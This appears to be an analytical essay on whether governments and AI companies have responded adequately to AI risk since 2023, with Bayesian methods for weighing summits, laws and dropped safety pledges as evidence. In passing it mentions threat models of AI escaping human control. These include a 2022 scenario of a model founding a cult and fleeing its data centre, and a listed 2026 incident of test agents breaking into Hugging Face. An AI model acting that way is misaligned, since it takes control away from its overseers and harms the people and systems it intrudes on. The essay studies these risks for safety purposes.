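# What the responses of governments and AI companies since 2023 show about civilisational adequacy

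## What civilisational adequacy means and what was expected before 2023

Civilisational adequacy is the question of whether a society's existing institutions take the measures a problem requires, well enough and in time. The phrase came into use among AI safety researchers, who apply it mainly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They worry that such systems could escape human control, or that people could use them to do enormous harm. To prevent this, companies would have to test their models and sometimes hold them back, governments would have to write and enforce rules, and states that distrust each other would have to agree on limits. A person can believe the technical problem is solvable and still expect disaster, because they doubt that anyone will solve it in time.

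That doubt strongly affects estimates of risk. Researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. A person's adequacy estimate is their probability that the response to advanced AI will be adequate. For example, someone might give catastrophe a 5 per cent chance after an adequate response and a 50 per cent chance after an inadequate one (the figures are invented). If their adequacy estimate is 20 per cent, their p(doom) is 41 per cent. If their adequacy estimate rises to 60 per cent, their p(doom) falls to 23 per cent, even though their view of the technology has not changed.

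Before 2023, people had to estimate adequacy from analogies, because there was hardly any response to AI to examine. Since then, governments have held summits, passed laws and founded safety institutes, which test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and study its risks. Companies have made pledges and revised them. To use any of this as evidence, we need to know what people expected beforehand and what they meant by "adequate".

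### Two meanings of adequacy

"Adequacy" has a narrow technical sense and a wide one, which are easy to confuse. The narrow sense comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) starts with the stock market, where thousands of well-paid people compete to spot mispriced shares and whoever finds one gets rich by correcting its price. He thinks modern civilisation estimates the short-term relative prices of shares better than it estimates anything else.

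Yudkowsky's contrasting case is the Bank of Japan, which in his view created too little money for years. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and outsiders who knew better could neither overrule them nor profit from their knowledge, so the mistake could last. In 2013 the bank changed course under new leadership, and real growth of 2.3 per cent followed. Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked, and one spell of growth is weak evidence for his diagnosis. The example is still useful because it illustrates how errors persist where nobody who can fix them gains by doing so.

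Yudkowsky calls a part of society adequate when people have already made the cheap improvements. For example, it is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to save that many lives for that little money. He uses a toy model of academic research to show how a system of eager people can fail this test. In the model, researchers take on any visible project that promises two citations per day of work, and grantmakers fund any project that brings enough prestige per dollar. A project that brings neither citations nor prestige goes undone, even if it would do great good very cheaply. One altruistic researcher can't change this because no grantmaker will fund the project, and one altruistic grantmaker can't find a qualified researcher to do the work.

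Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups: the people who decide are not the people who benefit, the people who decide can't reliably learn what others know, or everyone is stuck in an arrangement that no one would gain by leaving on their own. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns about people who misuse this method by spotting one of these faults and immediately concluding that they can outdo the whole field. He advises building an explicit theory of the particular domain first.

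The wide sense is closer to what Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, called civilizational competence in a 2014 MIRI essay. *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* opens with a meeting of prominent people discussing ideas for improving the world. Someone proposed that countries copy one another's best practices, such as making organ donation opt-out, which can raise donation rates dramatically. Everybody agreed that this was obviously right and that it would never happen. Muehlhauser concluded that a civilisation that routinely fails at things like this should not be playing with self-improving AI.

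But he thought the question was still open. He noted that someone in 1950 might have predicted that humanity lacked the competence to avoid all-out nuclear war for fifty years, yet humanity did avoid it, if only barely. Countries also dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. So he proposed asking first how hard the problem is and in what ways, and then whether society will be competent enough to handle that kind of problem when it arrives. He warned that neither difficulty nor competence lies on a single scale, because different parts of a civilisation are good at different things.

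He sketched several reasons the problem would be difficult. Controlling a system cleverer than its makers has no precedent. There may be few tries, whereas people usually get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures. Competition also puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. He illustrated this with Thomas Schelling's observation that ice hockey players left to themselves almost never wore helmets, because playing without one gave a slight edge, though nearly all would have voted for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. Once everyone plays without a helmet, nobody has that edge, but players still get injured.

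A society can be adequate in one of these senses and inadequate in the other. A country might make every easy improvement available and still fail at a problem that is hard enough. It might also miss thousands of opportunities and get through, because AI turned out to be easy to control or because the country happened to be good at the few measures that mattered. Yudkowsky's test measures how well a system uses its opportunities, not how much the problem demands. The organ donation example has the same weakness. It shows that institutions neglect easy gains when the people in charge lose nothing by it, which is a different situation from a danger that threatens those people themselves.

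### What an adequate response consists of

From here on the word has the wide sense, which still bundles together several things that can come apart. At least five have to go right:

- **Attention.** People with power notice the danger and believe in it.
- **Will.** They accept real costs to deal with it.
- **Technical quality.** The measures they choose act on the actual danger.
- **Speed.** The measures are in place before the danger arrives.
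- **Follow-through.** Somebody keeps enforcing, paying for and updating them after the headlines move on.

Older problems show that one part can be present while another is missing. Climate change has had attention for decades but not enough will to act. Muehlhauser quotes the political scientist David Victor saying that the action needed to hold warming to two degrees is "so heroic that we're not going to see" it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies examined the mortgage securities that later collapsed, but the technical quality of their ratings was abysmal. The eradication of smallpox, complete by 1979, took decades of follow-through.

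The split also separates three hypotheses about how society responds to AI. If society is *inattentive*, it ignores the risk. If it is *ineffective*, it notices the risk but fails on at least one of the other four parts. If it is *adequate*, it gets all five right. Much of the news about AI policy is evidence of attention, which counts heavily against the first hypothesis but does little to distinguish between the other two.

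### The argument for hope, 2013

In 2013 Muehlhauser posted a rough case for optimism on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, and added that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument at all. He wanted to see what optimism would have to rest on. By "elites" he meant the world's main decision-makers in government and business. The argument has three premises:

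1. Visible signals will precede AI of human level.
2. If elites see such signals, they will take safety measures.
3. If they take safety measures, they will come through the creation of AI just fine.

The case for expecting visible signals was that insights in AI often need years of small adjustments before they pay off, and that performance in vision, speech, games and other fields had mostly risen along smooth curves. As AI approached, machines would reach human level on new tests more and more often, which would change people's minds. People could also chart progress towards AI that improves itself. And if AI succeeded, it would probably do so for reasons that researchers of the time could understand.

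The argument that signals would lead to measures was based on precedent and self-interest. Governments had dealt effectively with the risk from asteroids and were devoting large resources to climate change. An AI catastrophe would also kill the decision-makers and their people, so personal and tribal selfishness would favour caution in a way it might not with climate change. Information was also becoming easier to get.

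The claim that the measures would suffice had the least support. One argument for it was that leaders could find the best experts by simple rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes. Others were that the AI designs easiest to build might also be ones whose tendency to act is easy to adjust, and that early AI systems could help make later ones safe. The statement that arms races were "not insurmountable" was more an assertion than an argument.

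Muehlhauser had three replies, and each lands on a different premise. He put the chance that no visible signals would precede AI at more than 10 per cent. He observed that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. And he thought their safety measures would probably be insufficient. He left all three undeveloped, but the arithmetic of a chain helps him. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain holds only about 51 per cent of the time. An optimist needs high confidence in every link. (A broken link does not guarantee catastrophe, of course, since the problem might turn out to be easy.)

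At Muehlhauser's request, MIRI then commissioned Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to study how policy-makers had handled comparable problems in the past. MIRI published the first results, *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, in September 2013. Muehlhauser and Sinick listed six features that would make a past case informative: the threat comes at a somewhat unpredictable time, the world has very little experience with it, a good outcome needs difficult global coordination, preparation takes careful work, policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and the stakes are global.

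Most candidates were poor matches for AI risk. The harms of climate change fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have far less personal reason to prevent them. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, had expected losses of between $30 million and $30 billion a year, too small to compare. Smallpox had been around for millennia before anyone set out to eradicate it. The best match was the 2008 financial crisis, which hurt a very broad range of people, apparently including many of the powerful, who still failed to see it coming and coordinate. Senior officials had ignored a regulator, Brooksley Born, who warned about excessive borrowing. Some risks fell under no agency's remit, so each agency could regard them as someone else's job. Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal successfully with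 AI risk.

"Small" is about right, because Sinick's account of the financial crisis rested on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI described the investigation as shallow. He also looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis and judged it evidence against elites even if the chance of all-out nuclear war had been only 1 per cent, since everyone involved had the strongest reasons to avoid it. The CFC case was evidence in the other direction, since governments may have dealt with that global risk surprisingly fast. The project settled nothing, but it identified which features of a precedent matter. Of these, optimists and pessimists most need to argue about incentives.

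### Early predictions

Muehlhauser also collected earlier comments on the subject in *Elites and AI* (2013), with the caveat that they represent no particular group. The economist James Miller expected a race. If the first country to build superhuman AI could shut down its rivals' projects, the United States and China might each go fast despite knowing that haste could destroy the world. Each would want to win if the other went slowly and would refuse to lose if the other went fast. Miller thought companies might take similar risks, because a company whose gamble ended the world would face no extra loss, with no one left to collect. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but did not say why.

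Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, saw reason for hope because nobody would profit if AI ran away and killed everyone, whereas somebody would have profited from a German atomic bomb. Sinick was also optimistic, pointing out that only two nuclear weapons have been used in war and that even people who care nothing for the distant future have a reason to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes.

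Two entries in the collection contain predictions specific enough to check. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, thought that even with steady progress and apparent success at safety, some AI would eventually escape human control. He thought there might be "a last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" to slow AI down, but expected it to come too late. Paul Christiano, who later became one of the field's best-known researchers, expected it to be fairly clear some time in advance, perhaps years, that broadly human-level AI was coming. He expected governments and researchers to grow more concerned, and companies to keep improving control because poorly controlled AI is worth less to its owners. He also expected each new control problem to resemble a slightly easier one that people had already faced.

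Dai was a pessimist and Christiano an optimist, but both could imagine governments taking notice of AI before the end. They disagreed about what that would achieve. Many governments have taken notice since 2023, but because this fits both forecasts, it is little evidence of which man was right.

### No fire alarm

The best-known prediction in this literature is usually read as one about attention. It comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which was published in October 2017 and carried in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire and let smoke drift into the room. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting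 with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people ignore smoke more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that it signals a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he could not recall an alarm in his own life that had gone off because of a real fire. But an alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. He argued that there will never be an equivalent for AI, because people will always be able to dispute what the warning signs mean.

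His grounds were partly historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he ran one. If the people leading the work can be so wrong, outsiders have little chance of predicting its progress. Surveys gave little reason for confidence either. AI researchers asked when machines could do all occupations gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 121 years, while those asked a slightly different question, about all tasks, said 44 years.

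Yudkowsky predicted that before an actual running AGI there would be no unmistakable sign that everyone recognises and agrees on, whether ten, five or two years ahead. He allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, and that it might then be respectable to say that AGI was ten or fifteen years off, but he still expected prominent researchers to go on denying it. People have since tested this prediction against events it doesn't cover. It rules out consensus, but not a summit, a statute or a warning from eminent scientists. He also made a riskier prediction in passing, that if general panic came at all, it would be "set off by a Hollywood movie, and focused on relatively trivial dangers". Public alarm about extinction that followed from real progress in AI would count against that.

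The essay also describes what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure, which bears more directly on adequacy. He argues that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number stored in plain text will not become careful after someone leaks a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to respond well to the leak would never have set up such a system. On this view, a warning incident, meaning a visible AI failure short of catastrophe, will not make an incompetent system competent.

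Yudkowsky offers little evidence for this striking claim, and his own favourite example fits it poorly. The Bank of Japan persisted in what he considered a gross error, then abruptly reversed itself once a new prime minister and a new governor arrived. Perhaps the law holds only while the same people stay in charge, which would make it much weaker, since democracies replace those people fairly often.

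The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought warnings could be unambiguous, and proposed watching for "canaries", AI milestones that would give ample notice before AGI. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists the assumptions this needs, including that AGI arrives long after the milestones are reached. If it doesn't, people would need to start worrying before the milestones are reached. Etzioni's proposal repeats the "visible signals" premise of 2013 and has the same gap, because a signal helps only if there is enough time left to act on it.

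The pessimism rested on an assumption about how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team working in a basement until its program is clever enough to rewrite itself. Governments could hardly respond to a project they couldn't see. Someone who expects large companies to sell increasingly powerful systems to the public should expect far more attention, whatever they think of governments.

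### What people expected in 2022

By 2022 AI was an industry, and the predictions became more concrete. In *The next decades might be wild* (15 December 2022), Hobbhahn imagined a series of warning incidents. Somebody uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people. Another model tries to found a cult that would free it, then tries to escape from its data centre. A medical model hacks a large computing cluster and contacts strangers online to enrol them in an experiment. In his scenario, people are concerned by each event but forget it as quickly as they would an oil spill or a cryptocurrency fraud. In 2023, Matthew Barnett called this habit in forecasting the assumption of an inattentive humanity.

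Stefan Schubert, a researcher who writes about the psychology of altruism, objected in a comment. He argued that people understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them fear an endless series of worse ones, but that they would be much more alarmed by harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. This disagreement is unusually easy to test, because any serious AI incident will show whether the public and politicians move on within days. The test covers only attention, since Schubert did not claim that an alarmed public would get good policy. In April 2023, Hobbhahn added a note saying that his timelines had been too long and he now expected many of the developments he had placed in the 2030s to come before 2030, which would leave less time for any response.

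A public question session on 2 March 2022 followed a series of conversations that MIRI had hosted in late 2021. *AI views and disagreements AMA* lists the panel as Christiano, Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Nate Soares. One participant tried to define the question more systematically. They suggested that a major disagreement about AI strategy is over whether civilisation is "generally adequate", and broke this into smaller questions. Will the main AI organisations realise that AI could end the world, and have any process for handling that? Will government intervention do more good than harm? How quickly will the field take up promising advances, in capability or in safety? How many sensible people are thinking about AGI at all?

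The fullest answer came from someone at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, very likely Shah, the only panellist who worked there. He was more than 95 per cent confident that even the big technology companies would have some such process. He expected regulation to help on balance, except in military races, where he leaned towards expecting harm. His main reasons were that it is hard to do worse than no regulation and that almost any rules would slow companies down. He thought civilisation was "pretty pathetic" compared with what it could accomplish, but also that it runs mostly smoothly and that the people running it do reasonable things within their constraints.

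The questioner then asked how sufficient those company processes would be. That is much harder to answer than whether they exist, and confidence that they will exist is not evidence that they will be sufficient. The DeepMind respondent did not regard adequacy as the main disagreement. He thought p(doom) depended mainly on how strong human oversight of a model must be before the model does what its overseers intend, and on whether the people training the most powerful systems have oversight that strong. Adequacy affects the second of these. Asked what would change his mind, he wanted a theory of how societies respond that explained dull cases, such as seatbelt rules, property taxes and the light regulation of knives, as well as famous ones such as Covid-19, but nobody produced one.

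Around the turn of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, commented on an essay by the researcher Katja Grace that ordinary people grasp the danger easily. He said he had tested this on Uber drivers, random academics and strangers at social events, and that it takes only one sentence to explain that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause trouble. He accused the LessWrong community of discounting outsiders and therefore planning more drastic action than the situation called for. Critch had said earlier that AI companies could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help with regulation. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, had asked in reply how that would lead governments to stop dangerous AI in a world that does not even ban gain-of-function research, the deliberate enhancement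 of viruses.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that of course outsiders might recognise the risk, but "the question is what happens next". He had seen many people realise how powerful AI could be and then go off to build it. The Covid-19 pandemic had also left him less hopeful about coordinating with the wider world. Another commenter added that people find it easier to grasp that advanced AI is important than that it is dangerous. Critch's conversations were informal and nobody counted the results, so they show at most that the idea is not hard to convey. His opponents conceded this, but doubted that people who understood the risk would respond well.

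The events below, in date order, are the main ones against which people have since tested these expectations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Leading AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that AI poses a risk of extinction |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden issues an executive order on AI safety |
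| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and announces a safety institute |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
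| 10–11 February 2025 | The United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris summit |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a narrower law centred on transparency |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's rewritten safety policy takes effect without its earlier pledge to pause |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents, under test for hacking ability, break into the AI company Hugging Face |

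## How to turn a policy event into evidence

An event favours one view over another only if it is more probable under that view. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it is. If the ratio is 1, the event doesn't help anyone choose between the two views, however important it is in other ways. The attention of governments hardly helps to decide between Dai and Christiano, because their views made it about equally probable.

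Political scientists use the same reasoning to explain single historical cases, a practice they call process tracing. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, set out the steps, which rest on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For an AI policy event they come to this:

1. State the hypotheses and give each a prior, meaning its probability before the event.
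2. For each hypothesis, estimate how probable the event was if that hypothesis is true, as though the outcome were still unknown.
3. Multiply each prior by the matching estimate.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100 per cent. This is called normalising.

Most of the difficulty is in the estimates. Fairfield and Charman recommend imagining a world in which the hypothesis is true and asking how surprising the event would be there. To judge what a new safety institute shows, for example, we can imagine a society that has noticed the danger from AI but will fail to control it, and ask how often such a society would found an institute. It would probably do so quite often.

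They add that when a source makes a statement, the evidence is that this particular source said it, not what it said. Suppose a president's adviser says that congress passed a pension reform because the president had won over the public. If the president's staff had bribed congress, the adviser might well tell the same story, so the story does little to rule out bribery. Similarly, when a company says it will hold back dangerous models, we learn that the company said so. We then have to ask why it would say this in a society that handles AI well, and why it would say it in one that doesn't.

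### Why two hypotheses are too few

Fairfield and Charman warn against comparing a hypothesis with its negation, such as "society is adequate" with "society is not adequate", because the negation is usually too vague to predict anything. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. If the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, the glove might easily be there even though A is innocent. If the only other suspect is a stranger, this is much less likely. We therefore can't estimate how probable the glove is if A is innocent without specifying who else might be guilty.

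"Not adequate" has the same problem, because it covers both societies that ignore AI, which will rarely hold a summit about it, and societies that worry about AI but handle it badly, which may hold one every year. That is why there are three hypotheses: inattentive, ineffective and adequate. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argued that the events of that year had refuted the assumption that humanity would be inattentive. But he conceded that the world might take aggressive action on AI that was too poorly designed to change the probability of extinction much, which is the ineffective hypothesis.

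The same evidence can be nearly decisive against one rival explanation and almost useless against another. Fairfield studied why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax break for the rich in 2005. She thought the president had shamed it into agreeing by appealing to equality during an election campaign. Informants told her that the government had considered the same measure in several earlier reforms and had dropped it each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence about 1,000 times more probable on her explanation than on the theory that Chile's institutions encourage consensus, since the institutions had been the same all along. They judged it only about twice as probable on her explanation as on the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

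Three hypotheses are still a simplification. They have to be mutually exclusive, yet one country may be attentive while another isn't, and "ineffective" covers both responses that nearly work and responses that come nowhere close. Someone who needs a finer division, such as between measures that come too late and measures that would never have worked, can add it, but must then assign new priors and redo the calculation.

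### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that society is inattentive, a 40 per cent chance that it is ineffective and a 10 per cent chance that it is adequate. Then governments at a summit sign a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, as real governments have done since 2023. Later, an AI company drops a pledge to hold back models it can't make safe, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

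| | Inattentive | Ineffective | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Probability of the declaration | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Prior times that probability | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| After the declaration | 12% | 67% | 21% |
| Probability of the dropped pledge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After the dropped pledge | 14% | 78% | 8% |

The three products add up to 0.42, and dividing each by 0.42 gives the percentages after the declaration. The adequacy estimate has doubled, but 27 of the 38 points taken from inattention have gone to "ineffective".

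For the dropped pledge, this person reasons that an inattentive society and an ineffective one would be equally likely to let it happen, whereas in an adequate society regulators, customers or investors would usually make the company regret it. After both events, this person considers inattention unlikely and adequacy less likely than at the start. Someone who only counted one good event and one bad one would have missed both changes.

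Lumping the two kinds of failure together would have gone badly wrong here. The probability of the declaration given "not adequate" is about 0.37, the average of 0.1 and 0.7 weighted by the priors, so the declaration seems to favour adequacy by a ratio of nearly two and a half. If this person reused that ratio for five declarations in a row, their adequacy estimate would reach 91 per cent. With three hypotheses it would reach 47 per cent, because after one or two declarations hardly anyone believes in inattention any more, and further declarations do little to separate the hypotheses that are left. (Even 47 per cent is too high, since it treats the five summits as independent.)

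If the person had put the probability of the dropped pledge in an adequate society at 0.25 instead of 0.2, their adequacy estimate would have ended slightly above 10 per cent instead of below it. Nobody can defend a guess like this to the nearest 0.05, so the example can't really settle whether adequacy has gone up or down. The fall in inattention depends less on the exact guesses. Even if the declaration had a probability of 0.3 in an inattentive society, three times the original guess, its signing would still lower the probability of inattention from 50 per cent to 29 per cent.

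Fairfield and Charman acknowledge this weakness, saying that numbers can make vague judgements look precise and that, when the evidence is mixed, small changes in the estimates may reverse the conclusion. They suggest trying several priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own. Someone who began by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third would end at 9, 64 and 27 per cent, so they too would consider ineffectiveness most likely and adequacy less likely than before.

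Fairfield and Charman see the method as most useful for finding where people disagree. Two people with different adequacy estimates may have started with different priors, or they may differ over something specific, such as how often a serious society would let a company drop a safety pledge. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022) repeats a colleague's remark that researchers had to make these judgements anyway and that Bayesian analysis makes them transparent.

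### Announcements, costly acts and tested performance

In the example, the declaration had a probability of 0.9 in an adequate society and 0.7 in an ineffective one, a ratio of about 1.3. The statistician I. J. Good thought that people can't reliably judge differences in evidence much smaller than a ratio of 5 to 4 (1.25), so the evidence from the declaration is close to the smallest amount anyone could notice.

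An ineffective government has almost as much reason to sign a declaration as an adequate one. Voters are worried, other governments are signing, and the text obliges nobody to do anything. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains the general problem that actors who care little have an incentive to imitate those who care a lot. A signal that requires a sacrifice can separate them, because only those who care enough will make the sacrifice.

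Evidence about adequacy therefore comes in three grades: announcements, in which a body says something; costly acts, in which it binds itself or gives something up; and tested performance, in which it does the job when needed. The ratios in this table are again invented, to show roughly how the grades might compare.

| Grade | Example | Probability if ineffective | Probability if adequate | Ratio |
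|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Governments declare that AI is dangerous | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Costly act | A government pays for a well-staffed testing body | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Tested performance | That body finds a serious danger and gets the release stopped | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguished four kinds of cost in a 2023 brief on AI policy. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, such as large investments in testing facilities. Instalment costs fall due later, such as tracking how data centres use AI chips. Reducible costs also come at the start, but whoever bears them may recover them over time, as a company might if it invests in models that are easier to interpret. The fourth kind, "tying hands", means committing publicly, so that backing down will be embarrassing or worse.

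This last form can be hard to distinguish from a mere announcement, because a promise constrains a company only if somebody will punish the company for breaking it. If a company abandons a safety pledge and loses no staff, customers or investors, the pledge was weak evidence of commitment from the start, and similar pledges from other companies deserve less weight too.

An act that requires sacrifice is good evidence of will, but much weaker evidence of technical quality. A government can spend a billion dollars testing for the wrong thing. Only performance shows that a measure works, and we have few chances to observe it because most safety measures aren't really tested until something starts to go wrong. Success in a small test may also not predict success in a large one.

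People tend to give weak evidence too much weight and strong evidence too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which 500 people judged which of two possibilities was true after seeing a signal whose known reliability varied across 16 levels. People treated signals that were right only slightly more than half the time as though they were twice as strong as they were, and reacted too little to signals that were right more than two thirds of the time. The switch came at about 64 per cent. When given the chance to buy signals, people also bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. As evidence for adequacy over ineffectiveness, the invented summit declaration is equivalent to a signal that is right 56 per cent of the time, which is in the range where people overreact.

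An abstract laboratory game may not tell us much about how experts read AI policy. But Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern where people had real money at stake, in more than five million sports bets and in options on the American stock market. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news meant little. Most AI policy news is also weak evidence about a distant outcome. Someone who follows every summit but skips the enforcement reports is making much the same mistake as the people who bought weak signals.

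### Hindsight and one-sided counting

After an event, it is easy to believe that one's own theory predicted it. A pessimist can explain a new AI law as politicians putting on a show and a vetoed one as politicians not caring. If both outcomes fit the theory equally well, neither is evidence for it. One can test this by checking what people who held each view wrote before the event, which is why dated, specific forecasts such as Hobbhahn's 2022 scenario are useful. If there are no such forecasts, one can imagine that the opposite had happened and see whether the theory would explain that equally well.

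A related mistake is to count a veto as bad news without having counted the bill's passage as good news. This violates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that the estimate one holds now must equal the average of the estimates one would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In the summit example, the probability of adequacy would have risen from 10 to 21 per cent with a declaration and fallen below 2 per cent without one. The chance of a declaration was 42 per cent, so the weighted average is the original 10 per cent.

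Suppose that a safety bill is on a governor's desk and someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that society is adequate. They think the governor would have a 50 per cent chance of signing if society is adequate and a 25 per cent chance if it isn't. A signature should then raise their estimate to 33 per cent, and a veto should lower it to 14 per cent. It would be inconsistent to lower the estimate after a veto but leave it unchanged after a signature.

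The legislature's vote is also evidence. If the bill's passage had raised the estimate from 16 to 20 per cent, the veto would lower it to 14, two points below where it started. Someone who ignored the passage would go from 16 to 11. Counting vetoes but not passages over enough bills would make almost any legislature look hopeless. One precaution is to write down, before each decision, the estimate one would hold after either outcome, and to check that the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each outcome, equals the current estimate.

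The same rule limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their probability for something will later double. Someone whose adequacy estimate is 10 per cent, but who is fairly sure it will be 20 per cent after the next few summits, should raise it now.

It can be legitimate to expect an estimate to move in a particular direction, because many small changes one way can balance a rare large change the other way. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the next summit will produce a declaration can expect to raise their adequacy estimate slightly, as long as they would cut it heavily if the summit produced nothing. Still, Carlsmith thinks people should generally expect the evidence to move them towards the truth. A firm pessimist about society who keeps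 having to revise upwards probably started too low.

An adequacy estimate that swings back and forth is also suspicious, because someone who updates correctly must on average become more certain as their beliefs move (Augenblick and Rabin 2021, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*). If the estimate rises after every summit, falls after every repeal, and is no more certain after three years, the changes were probably reactions to noise.

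### Events with a common cause

Likelihood ratios multiply when the events are independent, so a few modest ones can add up to a strong case. Three independent events that each favour adequacy over ineffectiveness by a ratio of 2 together favour it by 8. But if one cause produced all three, and once the first had happened the others were nearly certain to follow in either kind of society, the later two add almost nothing and the combined ratio is close to 2. Starting from the invented prior odds of 1 to 4 for adequate against ineffective, a ratio of 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, while a ratio of 2 gives only 1 to 2.

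The events of 2023 were far from independent. Barnett listed President Biden's executive order, the British summit, the statement on extinction, a congressional hearing, the open letter calling for a pause and extensive media coverage. He thought their timing strongly suggested one main cause, the impressive progress of language models. He may well be right, and if so, the list is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent events would be.

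Even in simple settings, people find it hard to correct for hearing the same information more than once. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2017) reports experiments in which many people counted the same information twice when it reached them by different routes, and their beliefs swung too far as a result. The paper's main example of a source of such overlapping signals is the news media.

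Using different sources doesn't by itself solve the problem. Fairfield and Charman describe a researcher who hears a story from an informant and then finds it in a newspaper printed seven months earlier. The informant may have got the story from the newspaper. An event's value as evidence therefore depends on how surprising it would be, under each hypothesis, to someone who already knew about the earlier events. A second summit soon after a successful first one would surprise few people. A safety law that survives a change of government, or passes after public interest has faded, is more informative because the original cause is no longer supporting it.

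### Events whose direction people dispute

Unlike the events discussed so far, legislative events often don't clearly count as evidence for or against adequacy. A blocked rule may have been a bad one, which an adequate society would also have blocked.

Barnett gives the example of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the United States Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The law made it illegal to get around the technical locks on copyrighted material, even where the copying was lawful. Some critics argue that this discouraged cryptography research around the world and left computer systems less secure, while doing little to stop piracy. Anyone who judged Congress in 1998 only by whether it acted on a new technology would have counted the law as a success.

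The ratio shrinks quickly when it is unclear whether a rule is good or bad. Suppose an adequate society enacts a good rule with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.2, while an ineffective society enacts a good rule with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.6. If the rule is certain to be good, its enactment favours adequacy by a ratio of 3. If the rule is only 60 per cent likely to be good, the ratio falls to about 1.2, which is weaker evidence than the summit declaration. At 50 per cent the ratio is 1, so the enactment is not evidence either way.

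To judge how much a policy event shows about civilisational adequacy, one can ask whether people equally worried about AI agree that the proposed rule would have helped. If they disagree, the event should barely change anyone's estimate of adequacy, and the rule's details deserve more attention than whether it passed.

### Credit and memory

A small movement can produce policy events that look like institutions responding on their own. Barnett thought the response of 2023 owed more to the language models than to any special push from effective altruists, whose movement was the source of much of the concern about AI risk. The cause matters for the forecast because governments that respond whenever a technology becomes visibly powerful will probably do so again, whereas a response brought about by a few dozen well-placed campaigners may stop when they lose their funding or access.

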